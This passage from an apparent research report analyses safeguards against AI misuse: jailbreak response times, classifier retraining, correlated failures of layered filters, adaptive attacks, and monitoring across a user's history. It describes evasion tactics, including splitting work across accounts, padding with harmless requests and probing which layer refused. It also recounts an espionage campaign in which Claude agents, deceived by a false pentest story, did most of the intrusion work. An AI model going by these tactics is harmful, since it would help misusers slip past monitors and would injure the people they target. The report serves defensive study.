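Staff may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing that existing tools don't, the overall level is 0 regardless of the other scores. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbroken model that discovered it in December 2021 would have been dangerous, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it.

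Under that rule, the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report would also score 0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Yet the finding led to Fable 5's removal for nearly three weeks. Anthropic published the draft after this episode, arguing that governments have no agreed standard for when to act.

Because of the last item on the list, a jailbreak can become more severe even if the jailbreak itself stays the same. It scores 0 for ease of discovery if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, but gets the full score if someone posts it on a forum the next day. The provider's deadline therefore depends partly on whether other people keep the jailbreak confidential.

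### From one example to a new classifier

Once a provider has an example of a working jailbreak, it can try to block the whole family of similar attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Rapid Response* as an alternative to building an unbeatable filter, since attackers had broken even strong defences within hours of their release.

Suppose a pupil discovers that the homework tutor gives finished answers whenever the sum appears in a story about pirates. The school gives this one example to a language model, which describes the trick and writes a thousand new requests that use it on other sums. The school then retrains its classifier to tell these requests apart from ordinary homework questions. The ordinary questions should include some harmless pirate stories, or the classifier may learn to flag any story about pirates. Finally, the school adjusts the threshold so that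 the classifier flags no more harmless questions than before.

Peng and colleagues tested five ways of using such variants against six known kinds of jailbreak, on GPT-4o and two smaller open models. Retraining the input classifier worked best. Training it on variants of a single example of each kind reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of modified versions it had not been trained on by 93.6%. Text-matching rules written by a language model also stopped most of the original attacks but did much worse on the modified ones, as one would expect of rules that look for particular strings. Writing more variants of each example helped a great deal, but using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

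The experiment assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after sending the answer. It therefore gives good evidence that repairs can work, but none about how soon a provider would notice that it needs one.

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from the people it had invited to attack its first classifiers. It split the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half, retrained the classifier and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have needed about nine attempts on average before the retraining and about 190 after.

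Splitting the prompts by date makes this a better test than a random split, because a real classifier has to deal with attacks written after its training. But the later prompts came from the same programme and had the same goals, so they probably resembled the earlier ones more than an unrelated attacker's prompts would. The people who wrote them were also not trying to beat the retrained classifier. And an average of 0.53% could still include one universal jailbreak that works nearly every time.

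Anthropic reported that it could make a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but that deploying it could take days. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) treat deployment as a separate problem in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*. Their system copies the practice of antivirus companies, which also can't prevent every new attack. It includes a release platform that sends out new detection rules without interrupting customers.

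A quick repair can also make the filter worse for honest users. In Anthropic's test, the false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are much closer than ordinary traffic to what the filter is meant to block, and Anthropic thinks that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would probably undo much of the increase. But a provider that made five such repairs in a year without this step could end up blocking a large share of advanced biology questions. The classifier that closed the Amazon jailbreak also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

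Retraining doesn't close every jailbreak, and one that reveals a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence.

### The share of time exposed

Finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly matters because it determines how much of the time an attacker can use one. Suppose a provider has just completed a repair and no jailbreak works. After *U* days, someone finds a new one. The provider takes *D* days to detect it and another *R* days to repair it, and then the cycle begins again. One cycle lasts *U* + *D* + *R* days, and a working jailbreak exists for *D* + *R* of them:

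share of time exposed = (*D* + *R*) / (*U* + *D* + *R*)

| Days until the next jailbreak (*U*) | Days to detect it (*D*) | Days to repair it (*R*) | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% |
| 18 | 4 | 1 | 5/23 ≈ 22% |
| 18 | 1 | 10 | 11/29 ≈ 38% |
| 18 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1/19.1 ≈ 6% |
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 5/50 = 10% |

If detection takes three days longer, exposure more than doubles. To get back to 10%, the provider would need filters that last 45 days between jailbreaks instead of 18. Shortening the repair from a day to a couple of hours helps less than it might seem to, because most of the remaining exposure comes from the day the jailbreak goes unnoticed.

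Keeping exposure to one day in five requires *U* to be at least four times *D* + *R*, and keeping it to one day in ten requires at least nine times. Anthropic expects many repairs to take between one and ten days. If detection took one day and repair took ten, new jailbreaks would have to be at least 44 days apart to keep exposure to one day in five, and 99 days apart for one in ten.

The formula uses averages over many cycles and assumes that only one jailbreak works at a time. *U* may also grow, because many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses and one repair can close several undiscovered ones. *D* is the least certain quantity. A provider can estimate it only from jailbreaks it eventually detected, so the estimate will usually be too low because it leaves out those never detected, which have the longest delays.

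### The estimate and the record

Anthropic's May 2025 estimate of one day in five to ten, or less, is 10–20% or less in the formula. It counts only public jailbreaks, so one that a bounty hunter reports privately and Anthropic fixes before anyone publishes it counts as zero exposure. The measure suits Anthropic's main threat but leaves out people who find or buy their own jailbreak.

The record so far is better than the estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for these classifiers since their launch in May 2025. On 30 June it knew of none for Fable 5, although the model had been public for only three days.

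Anthropic's record on privately reported jailbreaks is less favourable. In February it said that it had repaired all but the most recent of them, but that the repairs had taken longer than it had hoped. It promised to work on this and to discuss it again in its next Risk Report. Slow repairs do not raise the public measure while the jailbreaks stay private, but a leak before a repair was ready would have left Anthropic with an unrepaired public jailbreak. Some of its good public record may therefore be due to luck or to the confidentiality agreements.

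The public measure can also miss a larger failure. Anthropic says that if its output filters are down and the model answers harmful questions as a result, it will treat this as somewhat like a universal jailbreak, though worse. It expected such periods to be rare, and repeated this in February 2026. By then, its contractors' conversations had been running without the biological classifiers for about nine months, and this continued until April. Roughly 50,000 people took part, according to thezvi. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse, so the episode may not count under its definition. But *D* was close to a year, and neither a bounty hunter nor a firm watching the dark web would have had reason to notice.

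### When a short exposure is enough

An exposure of 10% is tolerable only if the attacker needs sustained help. In the first row of the table, jailbreaks work for two days after every 18 days without one. A novice who needs advice throughout a 60-day project can get it on only about six of those days. Someone who needs help for a single evening can write down the questions in advance and wait for the next jailbreak, which would take about eight days on average and never more than 18. That delay would hardly hinder a person planning a serious attack.

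thezvi agrees with Anthropic that sustained help is the greater danger, but argues that one conversation could still matter a lot. A weapons project may be held up at only one or two points, and a good answer about those could be enough. thezvi also rejects the reassurance that current models have poor strategic judgement, since what the attacker lacks may be a particular technique or fact.

The two views may be about different people. The novice Anthropic describes gets stuck repeatedly and would need a jailbreak each time. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step fits thezvi's description better. Such people are much rarer, but periodic access would give them nearly everything they wanted from the model.

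The loss of competence that many jailbreaks cause would protect against short sessions as well as long ones. But Anthropic's evidence for this loss comes from limited testing, and OpenAI's best cyber jailbreak hardly reduced the model's competence.

The premise is weakest for cyberattacks. A fix the next day would not have stopped the criminals who took control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic seems to recognise this. For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, it has promised to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. These measures should speed up its response to a report, but they can't make anyone report a jailbreak sooner.

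### What a repair cannot undo

Closing a jailbreak prevents further use, but people who already used it still have the answers they received. If the model found a flaw in a hospital's software, the attacker can exploit it without further help from the model. The provider may be able to warn the hospital, ban the attacker or inform the police, but only if it knows what happened.

The response to a jailbreak also has to cover past conversations. A classifier trained on variants of the jailbreak also works well for searching old conversations for the same technique. The search can show who used it first, what they asked and whether they got an answer. Anthropic's old ASL-3 standard listed escalating to law enforcement and retaining any necessary logs, alongside quick fixes, as examples of rapid remediation.

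The provider can search only the exchanges it still stores. Suppose a bounty hunter reports a jailbreak on 20 March that someone else has been using since 25 February. If the provider deletes conversations after 14 days, a search that day reaches back only to 6 March. It will miss anyone who used the jailbreak only in the first nine days, and those early users include the person who first found it.

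Anthropic had logs of what the contractors did with their key to Mythos Preview, and after reviewing them it judged the risk to be low. thezvi agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have been working on biological weapons, and would worry more that they were copying the model. Without the logs, Anthropic could still have revoked the key, but it would have had to guess what the contractors had used it for. It would also have to guess after a jailbreak by any customer whose contract requires Anthropic to discard every exchange.

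## How much protection the layers give together

Every layer of a safety stack misses something, so the value of having several depends on how often they all miss the same attempt. The usual argument for defence in depth starts from two premises: each layer misses some share of harmful attempts, and whether one layer misses an attempt has no bearing on whether the others do. If an attempt succeeds only by getting past every layer, its chance of success is the product of the miss rates:

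P(all miss) = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

A layer's miss rate is 100% minus its recall. If three filters miss 10%, 20% and 30% of attempts, and their misses are independent, together they would miss 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.6%. A company could then build a very strong stack out of mediocre layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme case, in which ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion. But if the ten always failed on the same occasions, the stack would fail one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard.

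### A blind spot that every layer shares

Suppose the three filters keep the same miss rates, but 5% of attempts use a disguise that none of them can recognise. Of 10,000 attempts, 500 then get past everything. The 10% filter misses 1,000 in total, so it misses 500 of the other 9,500, or 5.3%. By the same calculation, the 20% filter misses 15.8% of them and the 30% filter misses 26.3%. If these remaining misses are independent, about 21 of the 9,500 get past all three filters. The stack misses about 521 attempts in total, or 5.2%, almost nine times the 0.6% obtained by multiplying the three original miss rates.

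| Stack | Joint miss rate if misses are independent | Joint miss rate if 5% of attempts get past every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three filters missing 10%, 20% and 30% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| The weakest filter improved from 30% to 15% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| A fourth filter added to the original three, missing 10% | 0.06% | 5.0% |

Testing each filter separately would not show which column applies, because each filter's miss rate is the same in both. If the shared blind spot exists, improving one filter or adding another barely helps. Shrinking the blind spot from 5% to 1% would cut the original stack's joint miss rate to about 1.5%, even if no filter's own miss rate changed.

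Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protections that rely on different physical measurements, technologies or power sources.

For two layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

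Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. When ρ = 0, the joint miss rate is the product of the two layers' miss rates. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, a moderate correlation of 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 5.6%.

Published figures let us check the product against real pairs of safeguards. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 560 actions that they should block. The table below also includes OpenAI's July figures for its monitors on GPT-5.6, and it assumes that the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it.

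| Pair of checks | Each misses | Product | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology: questions and answers | 12.3% and 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity: questions and answers | 25.1% and 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |
| Yang: two Claude models as judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Yang: text patterns and one Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Pairs made up only of language models missed roughly four to five times as much as the product of their separate miss rates predicts. The pair of text patterns and the Claude judge came close to the prediction, presumably because matching patterns is so different from reading for meaning. Yang cautions that the test detected no link between their misses but did not prove independence. Nobody was trying to fool the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them. The patterns also missed 53% of the harmful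 actions in an area they weren't written for.

Designers who don't measure the overlap in misses may underestimate it. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed stack for government chatbots, assumes that two layers can miss the same attack more often than the product of their miss rates, but it caps the excess at 15% of the smaller miss rate. It bases that cap on its own list of attack types. In the three pairs of language models above, the excess was between 38% and 71% of the smaller miss rate.

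### Why layers miss the same attempts

Some harmful requests are hard for any filter to recognise, so even filters with nothing in common will tend to miss the same ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared safeguards around an open model and found that their failures were strongly correlated. Accounting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the correlation. On a model with stronger refusal training, it removed 34%.

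A company can increase the overlap in what its layers miss by building them from the same policy or base model. For example, if its written policy omits a newly discovered way to make a toxin, the language model that writes training examples from the policy will produce none about this method. Classifiers trained on those examples may then treat the method as harmless, and a human reviewer who follows the same policy may close the case. Using the same base model for several layers has a similar effect. The effect is stronger with self-assessment, which uses the same weights that produced the answer.

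Layers can also fail together if they all examine one conversation at a time, because they all miss a project that someone spreads over many conversations. Something outside the models can also cause a shared failure. A single setting removed both the biological classifiers and the recording of flagged traffic for Anthropic's contractors, although both layers may have worked well in tests.

Finally, attackers adapt by dropping the wordings that a filter blocks and keeping the ones that pass, so the attempts that reach a later monitor are mostly ones that another model has already missed. A monitor that catches 90% of ordinary violations may catch a much smaller share of these. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) found that no detector performed best under all its test conditions, so a miss rate from one test may not hold in another.

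### Tests against attackers who try again

Even a low joint miss rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts as 1 − (1 − *P*)ᴺ, where *P* is the joint miss rate. After 100 attempts, the chance is about 45% if *P* is 0.6% and over 99% if *P* is 5.2%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. A stack may block a request however often someone rephrases it, and an attacker who finds a blind spot can exploit it repeatedly.

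A test with a fixed set of prompts can't show how much persistence helps an attacker. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji compared such a test with an adaptive one in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (November 2026). They used 300 harmful requests on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their defence added safety instructions around the user's message. After answering, the model reread its answer in a fresh context and replaced it with a refusal if it judged the answer harmful. In the adaptive test, another language model had up to ten attempts at each request and could revise its prompt after each failure.

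| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, fixed prompts | Harmful requests that succeeded, up to ten attempts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unprotected | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, both defences | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, unprotected | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, both defences | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The combined defence helped in every comparison, but the fixed-prompt test greatly overstated its strength, especially on Qwen. If ten attempts had each succeeded independently at the fixed-prompt rate, the attacker would have succeeded on about 64% of requests for Qwen and 34% for Llama. The measured rates were lower, which suggests that some requests remained difficult however often the attacker tried. The harmless requests came from a set designed to resemble harmful ones, so the defence would refuse harmless requests much less often in ordinary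 use.

The study also shows the advantage of combining different kinds of check. On Qwen with fixed prompts, 20.3% of attacks succeeded against a single input defence. Adding another input defence reduced this only to 18.3%, while adding the check on the answer reduced it to 9.7%. Both input defences depend on the model following an added instruction, and in the adaptive test, 73% of the requests that succeeded against one also succeeded against the other.

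Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried a cheaper design, in which a classifier selected the prompts that needed protection. It classified 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The product formula doesn't apply to this design, because the later check never examines what the first one clears. If two stages each catch 90% of harmful exchanges and both must flag an exchange before the system blocks it, the system catches only about 81%. The same is true wherever a cheap first stage selects what a more expensive one examines, as in OpenAI's monitors and Anthropic's newest classifiers.

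A stronger attacker can go beyond rephrasing requests and develop an attack against a specific stack of filters. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) put separate filters on the questions and answers of another open model, Qwen3-14B. None of the ready-made attacks they tried succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests. An attack developed against this stack succeeded on 71% of them, even though the filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests. When the researchers developed the attack on a substitute stack instead, it succeeded on 33%.

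The more successful attack relied on knowing which component had blocked each attempt, so McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to make all refusals look alike. Bayoumi and colleagues were less hopeful about withholding information. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, their attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't. Both findings may be right because the attackers worked differently. Hiding the source of a refusal may hamper an attacker who tries to defeat the layers one at a time, but do little against one who just keeps rewording the request.

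These research stacks are weaker than the best commercial ones. Anthropic's bounty programme also tests combined filters against adaptive attacks, and its participants have found very few serious flaws in the newest design. But McKenzie and colleagues reported that attacking one component at a time also revealed vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

### When another layer is worth having

Defenders reply that layers need not be independent to be worthwhile, because a new layer helps whenever it catches something the others miss. In the example with a shared blind spot, the best filter alone misses 10% of attempts and all three together miss 5.2%. Yang's two Claude judges together also missed 5.2%, compared with 10.5% for one judge. That is more than the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, but still an improvement on one judge. McKenzie and colleagues broke their own stack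 and still conclude that layering works.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify every additional layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak refusal training. Under their main attack, 74% of harmful requests succeeded against the unprotected model and 3% against the best single safeguard, a separate model that judged questions and answers. With all seven safeguards, 2% succeeded, too small a difference to show that the other six helped. The seven together refused 83% of harmless requests, while the best safeguard alone refused 26%. A different attack, with far fewer attempts, succeeded against that safeguard 19% of the time, so the 3% result depended partly on the attack used.

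Without the best safeguard, attacks succeeded against the remaining six on 57% of requests. Tests of each safeguard alone would have predicted 47%, the share of requests on which all six failed. Individual tests also underestimated wrongful refusals. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83%. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes the input the others receive. A company therefore has to test the complete stack in the order it will run.

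How much a layer adds to the others can also differ greatly from how well it works alone. Yang added rules for cloud services to the text patterns, which cut their standalone miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But combining the improved patterns with any three of the judges caught the same cases as before, because the judges had already caught the extra ones. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be the better investment if it fails in different circumstances.

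Defenders can also object that adaptive tests make attacks easier than they are in practice. In the test by Bayoumi and colleagues, the attacker could fail nine times without penalty. A real user who made nine obvious attempts might lose their account before the tenth. Layers that detect misuse provide that protection, which has to be measured differently.

### Measuring layers that detect misuse afterwards

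Suppose the real-time filters let 2% of harmful attempts through, and a monitor later misses 20% of those. Multiplying the two shows that 0.4% of attempts succeed and stay unnoticed, but users still received answers to 2%. The monitor may shorten the misuse that follows, so a better measure of its effect is how long the provider takes to detect and stop that misuse.

For example, a fraudster might get one harmful answer a day. The monitor has a 50% chance of flagging each one, and reviewers take three days to close an account after a flag. On average, the first flag comes on the second day and the account closes on the fifth, after about five answers. A monitor that flagged every harmful answer would reduce this to four. Keeping the 50% monitor but closing the account within a day of a flag would reduce it to three.

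The calculation assumes that each answer gives the monitor a fresh chance to flag the account. If the monitor can't detect this fraudster's method, it may never flag the account, and the case would be missing from the average, as an undetected jailbreak would be. A provider should therefore report what share of known misuse it stopped within a day, a week and a month, and what share it never detected.

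A monitor with high recall can still raise flags at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks that users had split into smaller steps. When allowed to flag 10% of cases, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones. On a score that also required a flag at the right time, they scored 0.14 to 0.50 out of 1. Almost all the loss came from flags raised too early, often during preparatory steps. A reviewer who receives a flag that early may find nothing yet that justifies closing the account.

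Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose measuring both prevention and detection by the time an attacker must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered. One team attacks the filters and learns when the provider would have banned it, but keeps its accounts so that the test can continue. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If the attack takes 30 hours and would have led to four bans, and replacing each banned account takes five hours, the total is 50 hours.

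The developer then estimates how many people would persist that long. This estimate is the weakest part of the method because it rests largely on expert judgement about people whom nobody can survey. The method still has the advantage that outsiders can follow how a faster ban or a stronger filter changes the result.

### What outsiders would need to know

In July 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) noted that there were no public evaluations of the main AI companies' in-house monitoring systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have published much more since then, but mostly about one layer or about the real-time filters together. None of the figures discussed so far shows how many of the attempts that beat the filters also escaped the later monitoring. To let outsiders estimate that, a company would have to publish:

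- how every layer judged the same set of attempts, with each layer still giving its verdict after another had blocked the attempt;
- how often skilled attackers beat the complete stack, how long they took and what they knew about it;
- how many harmless requests the complete stack refused;
- how soon monitoring found test accounts that the reviewers hadn't been told about, and how many it never found;
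- how much real traffic each layer covers, after exemptions and zero-data-retention contracts.

The first item matters most for the product formula. Three layers can catch or miss an attempt in eight combinations, and the number of attempts in each would give the joint miss rate without assuming the layers are independent. Readers would also need to know how the company obtained those numbers. Hong, Wu and colleagues (*SoK*, revised 2026) reviewed 272 studies of attacks and defences and concluded that a success rate depends on the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the method of judging answers.

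Companies have good reason to keep attacks that work secret, but an attacker would learn little from totals of this kind. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could check the totals against the confidential records. It would also need to check the choice of test cases. If every case is a single conversation, the eight totals won't show whether the safeguards miss harmful projects spread over many conversations, so testers would have to use some accounts to pursue a harmful goal over several weeks.

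## Misuse that only a user's long-run history reveals

A fraudster might apply for remote jobs under forty invented names, using a language model to write the cover letters and prepare for the interviews. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a real scheme of this kind. Each letter looks ordinary on its own, so a classifier that checks one letter at a time would miss the fraud. It becomes visible only when someone reviews the user's history and notices that the same user has applied under forty names.

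Examining a user's history can reveal harmful projects made up of requests that honest people also make. A safeguard that judges each exchange alone must treat identical exchanges alike, whoever sends them. If a fraudster asks for job application letters one at a time, the safeguard must either help the fraudster or refuse honest job-seekers too. Even a classifier with perfect recall would miss the project, because no single exchange in it is harmful, and adding more classifiers of the same kind wouldn't change that. Judging whole conversations helps only until the user opens a new chat for each letter.

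The argument shows that a stack made only of such safeguards can miss misuse, but not how much it misses. Anthropic and OpenAI both now accept that some gets through. Anthropic tells customers on its privacy site that it can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety systems for customers whose data the company doesn't keep evaluate each interaction individually, and that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions.

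### What the ASL-3 safeguards examined over time

In Anthropic's 2025 threat model, a novice trying to build a weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would create a long user history. Yet the safeguards Anthropic listed made little use of that history. The real-time classifiers judged a single exchange or conversation, and the plan for offline monitoring did not mention combining a user's conversations. The bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response addressed attack methods rather than individual users.

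As part of its access controls, Anthropic planned to keep monitoring the exempt customers it had vetted, but it described nothing similar for everyone else. The ASL-3 standard also suggested "historical analysis" as one way to monitor the system. Anthropic met that criterion with a plan to reassess its safeguards as a whole at least once a year.

Anthropic relied on its classifiers to stop attackers who ask only benign-looking questions. A good classifier might detect a trace of the attacker's purpose in the questions, but if there is none, it can block them only by also blocking honest people who ask the same things.

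Test results in the same report partly support Anthropic's answer. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions or answers in WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge close to that needed for weapons, and 72.3% in a test of practical virology. Neither set includes the most dangerous questions. Brown and colleagues found that two older Claude models, which relied on refusal training, answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions. The classifiers therefore blocked much of the material related to the most dangerous questions, and would often have refused someone assembling a biological project from it, along with many virologists. A later classifier that refuses fewer honest users may also block less of this material, and most kinds of fraud have no blocking classifier.

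### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

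The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as checking a network for weaknesses or testing whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Each agent had a plausible reason for its job and no information about the wider operation. Real testers send similar requests, so a classifier reading a single request would have had little evidence of misuse.

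The sessions together contained much stronger evidence. The same operation was targeting many organisations in several countries, some of them at once, and individual campaigns ran over several days. At its peak it sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type. Claude was also taking in far more data than it wrote, so Anthropic concluded that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader. A security firm with 30 clients might produce some of these patterns, but it could show a contract with each client to prove the work was authorised.

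According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and warned affected organisations where appropriate.

Anthropic doesn't state which system raised the alarm or when the campaign began, so we can't tell from this case how quickly a history check works. Individual stages were fast. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the system behind it. In another, it took two to six hours to extract and sort a database. A review that needs several days of activity could stop such a campaign from spreading but would be too late for its first victims.

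The case is also an imperfect fit for the argument, because some of the jobs, such as creating a hidden account on the victim's system, were plainly harmful unless the victim had agreed to them. The false story about permission mattered as much as dividing the work. Anthropic responded to both by improving its cyber classifiers and developing new ways to investigate large operations spread over many sessions.

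### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor with access to a user's history can combine signals that are too weak to act on individually. Suppose a classifier gives every exchange a risk score, and honest users' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Misusers' scores follow the same curve shifted up by 0.3, and all the scores are independent. This signal is so weak that a randomly chosen exchange from a misuser would score higher than one from an honest user only about 58% of the time.

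The provider is willing to flag 1% of honest users by mistake. It could flag anyone whose score ever crosses a high threshold. An honest user with 40 exchanges has 40 chances to cross it, so the provider has to set the threshold at about 3.48, and the rule catches only about 3% of misusers. After 100 exchanges, honest users have had more chances to be flagged by mistake, so the threshold has to rise to about 3.72. Misusers have also had more chances to cross it, but the rule still catches only about 3% of them.

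Alternatively, the provider could average each user's scores. Chance variation shrinks as the number of exchanges grows, while the shift of 0.3 remains. The average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so a threshold of 2.33/√*n* flags 1% of honest users. The share of misusers above it is

share caught = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.3√*n*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

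| Exchanges in the history | Misusers caught by flagging any single high score | Misusers caught by averaging all scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 3% | about 8% |
| 40 | about 3% | about 33% |
| 100 | about 3% | about 75% |

Both columns use the same classifier. Averaging would catch 90% of misusers after about 145 exchanges. But a misuser caught after 100 exchanges already has 100 answers, and someone who needs only 40 would usually get them before being caught. The weapon-maker in Anthropic's threat model needs dozens of answers, so the monitor might or might not catch them in time.

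A misuser can undo most of this gain by splitting the work among accounts. If they spread 100 exchanges evenly over ten accounts, each account has only the 8% chance of a flag shown in the top row. The monitor would flag at least one of the ten about 58% of the time, but closing that account removes only a tenth of the project, and the misuser can open another. With 100 accounts of one exchange each, each account's chance of a flag is about 2%, close to an honest user's 1%. If the provider can tell that the ten accounts belong together, it can average all 100 scores and restore the 75% chance of a flag.

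A misuser can also hide the project among ordinary requests. If half of the 100 exchanges are harmless, the average shift falls to 0.15 and the monitor catches only about 20% of misusers, so a plain average works poorly against someone who expects it.

### Monitors that remember a user

Stateful monitoring uses information from a user's earlier exchanges. Brown and colleagues built one of the first benchmarks for it in 2025. They wanted questions that a weak model couldn't answer, that well-guarded models refused, and that a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions passed every test, along with some on cybersecurity.

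When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly, mainly because it refused. When a weaker model split them into smaller questions for GPT-5 and combined the answers, the pair got 50.6% right. These were multiple-choice questions, so the score doesn't measure how well someone could carry out a real project.

The smaller questions were also harder to recognise. A small filter that Brown and colleagues trained on examples of both kinds of attack had an AUC of 0.89 on jailbreaks but only 0.76 on the smaller questions. AUC is the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

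Their stateful monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of 10 to 400, and gave them to a language model to read together. With the open model Llama-3-70B as the reader, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the small filter as the reader, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so keeping the right prompts helped little when the reader couldn't connect them. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the latest ones, because a misuser could displace the latest ones by sending harmless requests. However, enough harmless requests still caused many more false alarms.

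Brown and colleagues assembled each history by drawing prompts at random, so the histories lack the order and purpose that a monitor might use in real projects. Real honest users are also far more varied than the simulated ones.

Tracking a sequence of messages also helps within a single conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96% of the harmful tasks, compared with 78% for one that read only the AI agent's latest message. But the extra context led to more premature alarms, and the share of harmful cases in which the first alarm came at the right time fell from 33% to 17%. A monitor that read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's latest action caught 94% of the harmful tasks, and its first alarm came at the right time in 43% of them.

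In the same benchmark, most monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the task became harmful. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because no harm followed, but for a monitor that assesses users, a refused request is still evidence about the person who made it.

### A checklist that lasts across sessions

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested the gap between sessions directly by dividing two harmful projects, one of them the preparation of a phishing attack, into parts and asking nine models for the parts in three ways. The attacks produced at least half of what the project needed 18.7% of the time when they asked for everything in one prompt, 26% when they made the requests one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when they made each request in a fresh session. Fewer of the failures in separate sessions were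 refusals. Dividing the work made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models.

Their monitor, Magnet, works like a checklist. To catch the pupil who collects hints until they add up to an exam paper, a teacher could list the paper's questions, tick each one for which the pupil has had a hint, and step in when there are enough ticks. Unrelated or repeated questions would add no ticks. Magnet does this with the parts of known attacks, ticking a part only if the model supplied it. It ignores the user's stated purpose, since anyone can invent a good reason.

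Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 simulated users. The harmless ones came from real ChatGPT conversations and from attacks that had failed.

| What the monitor judged | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| A checklist filled in over all sessions | 75.0% | about 95% |

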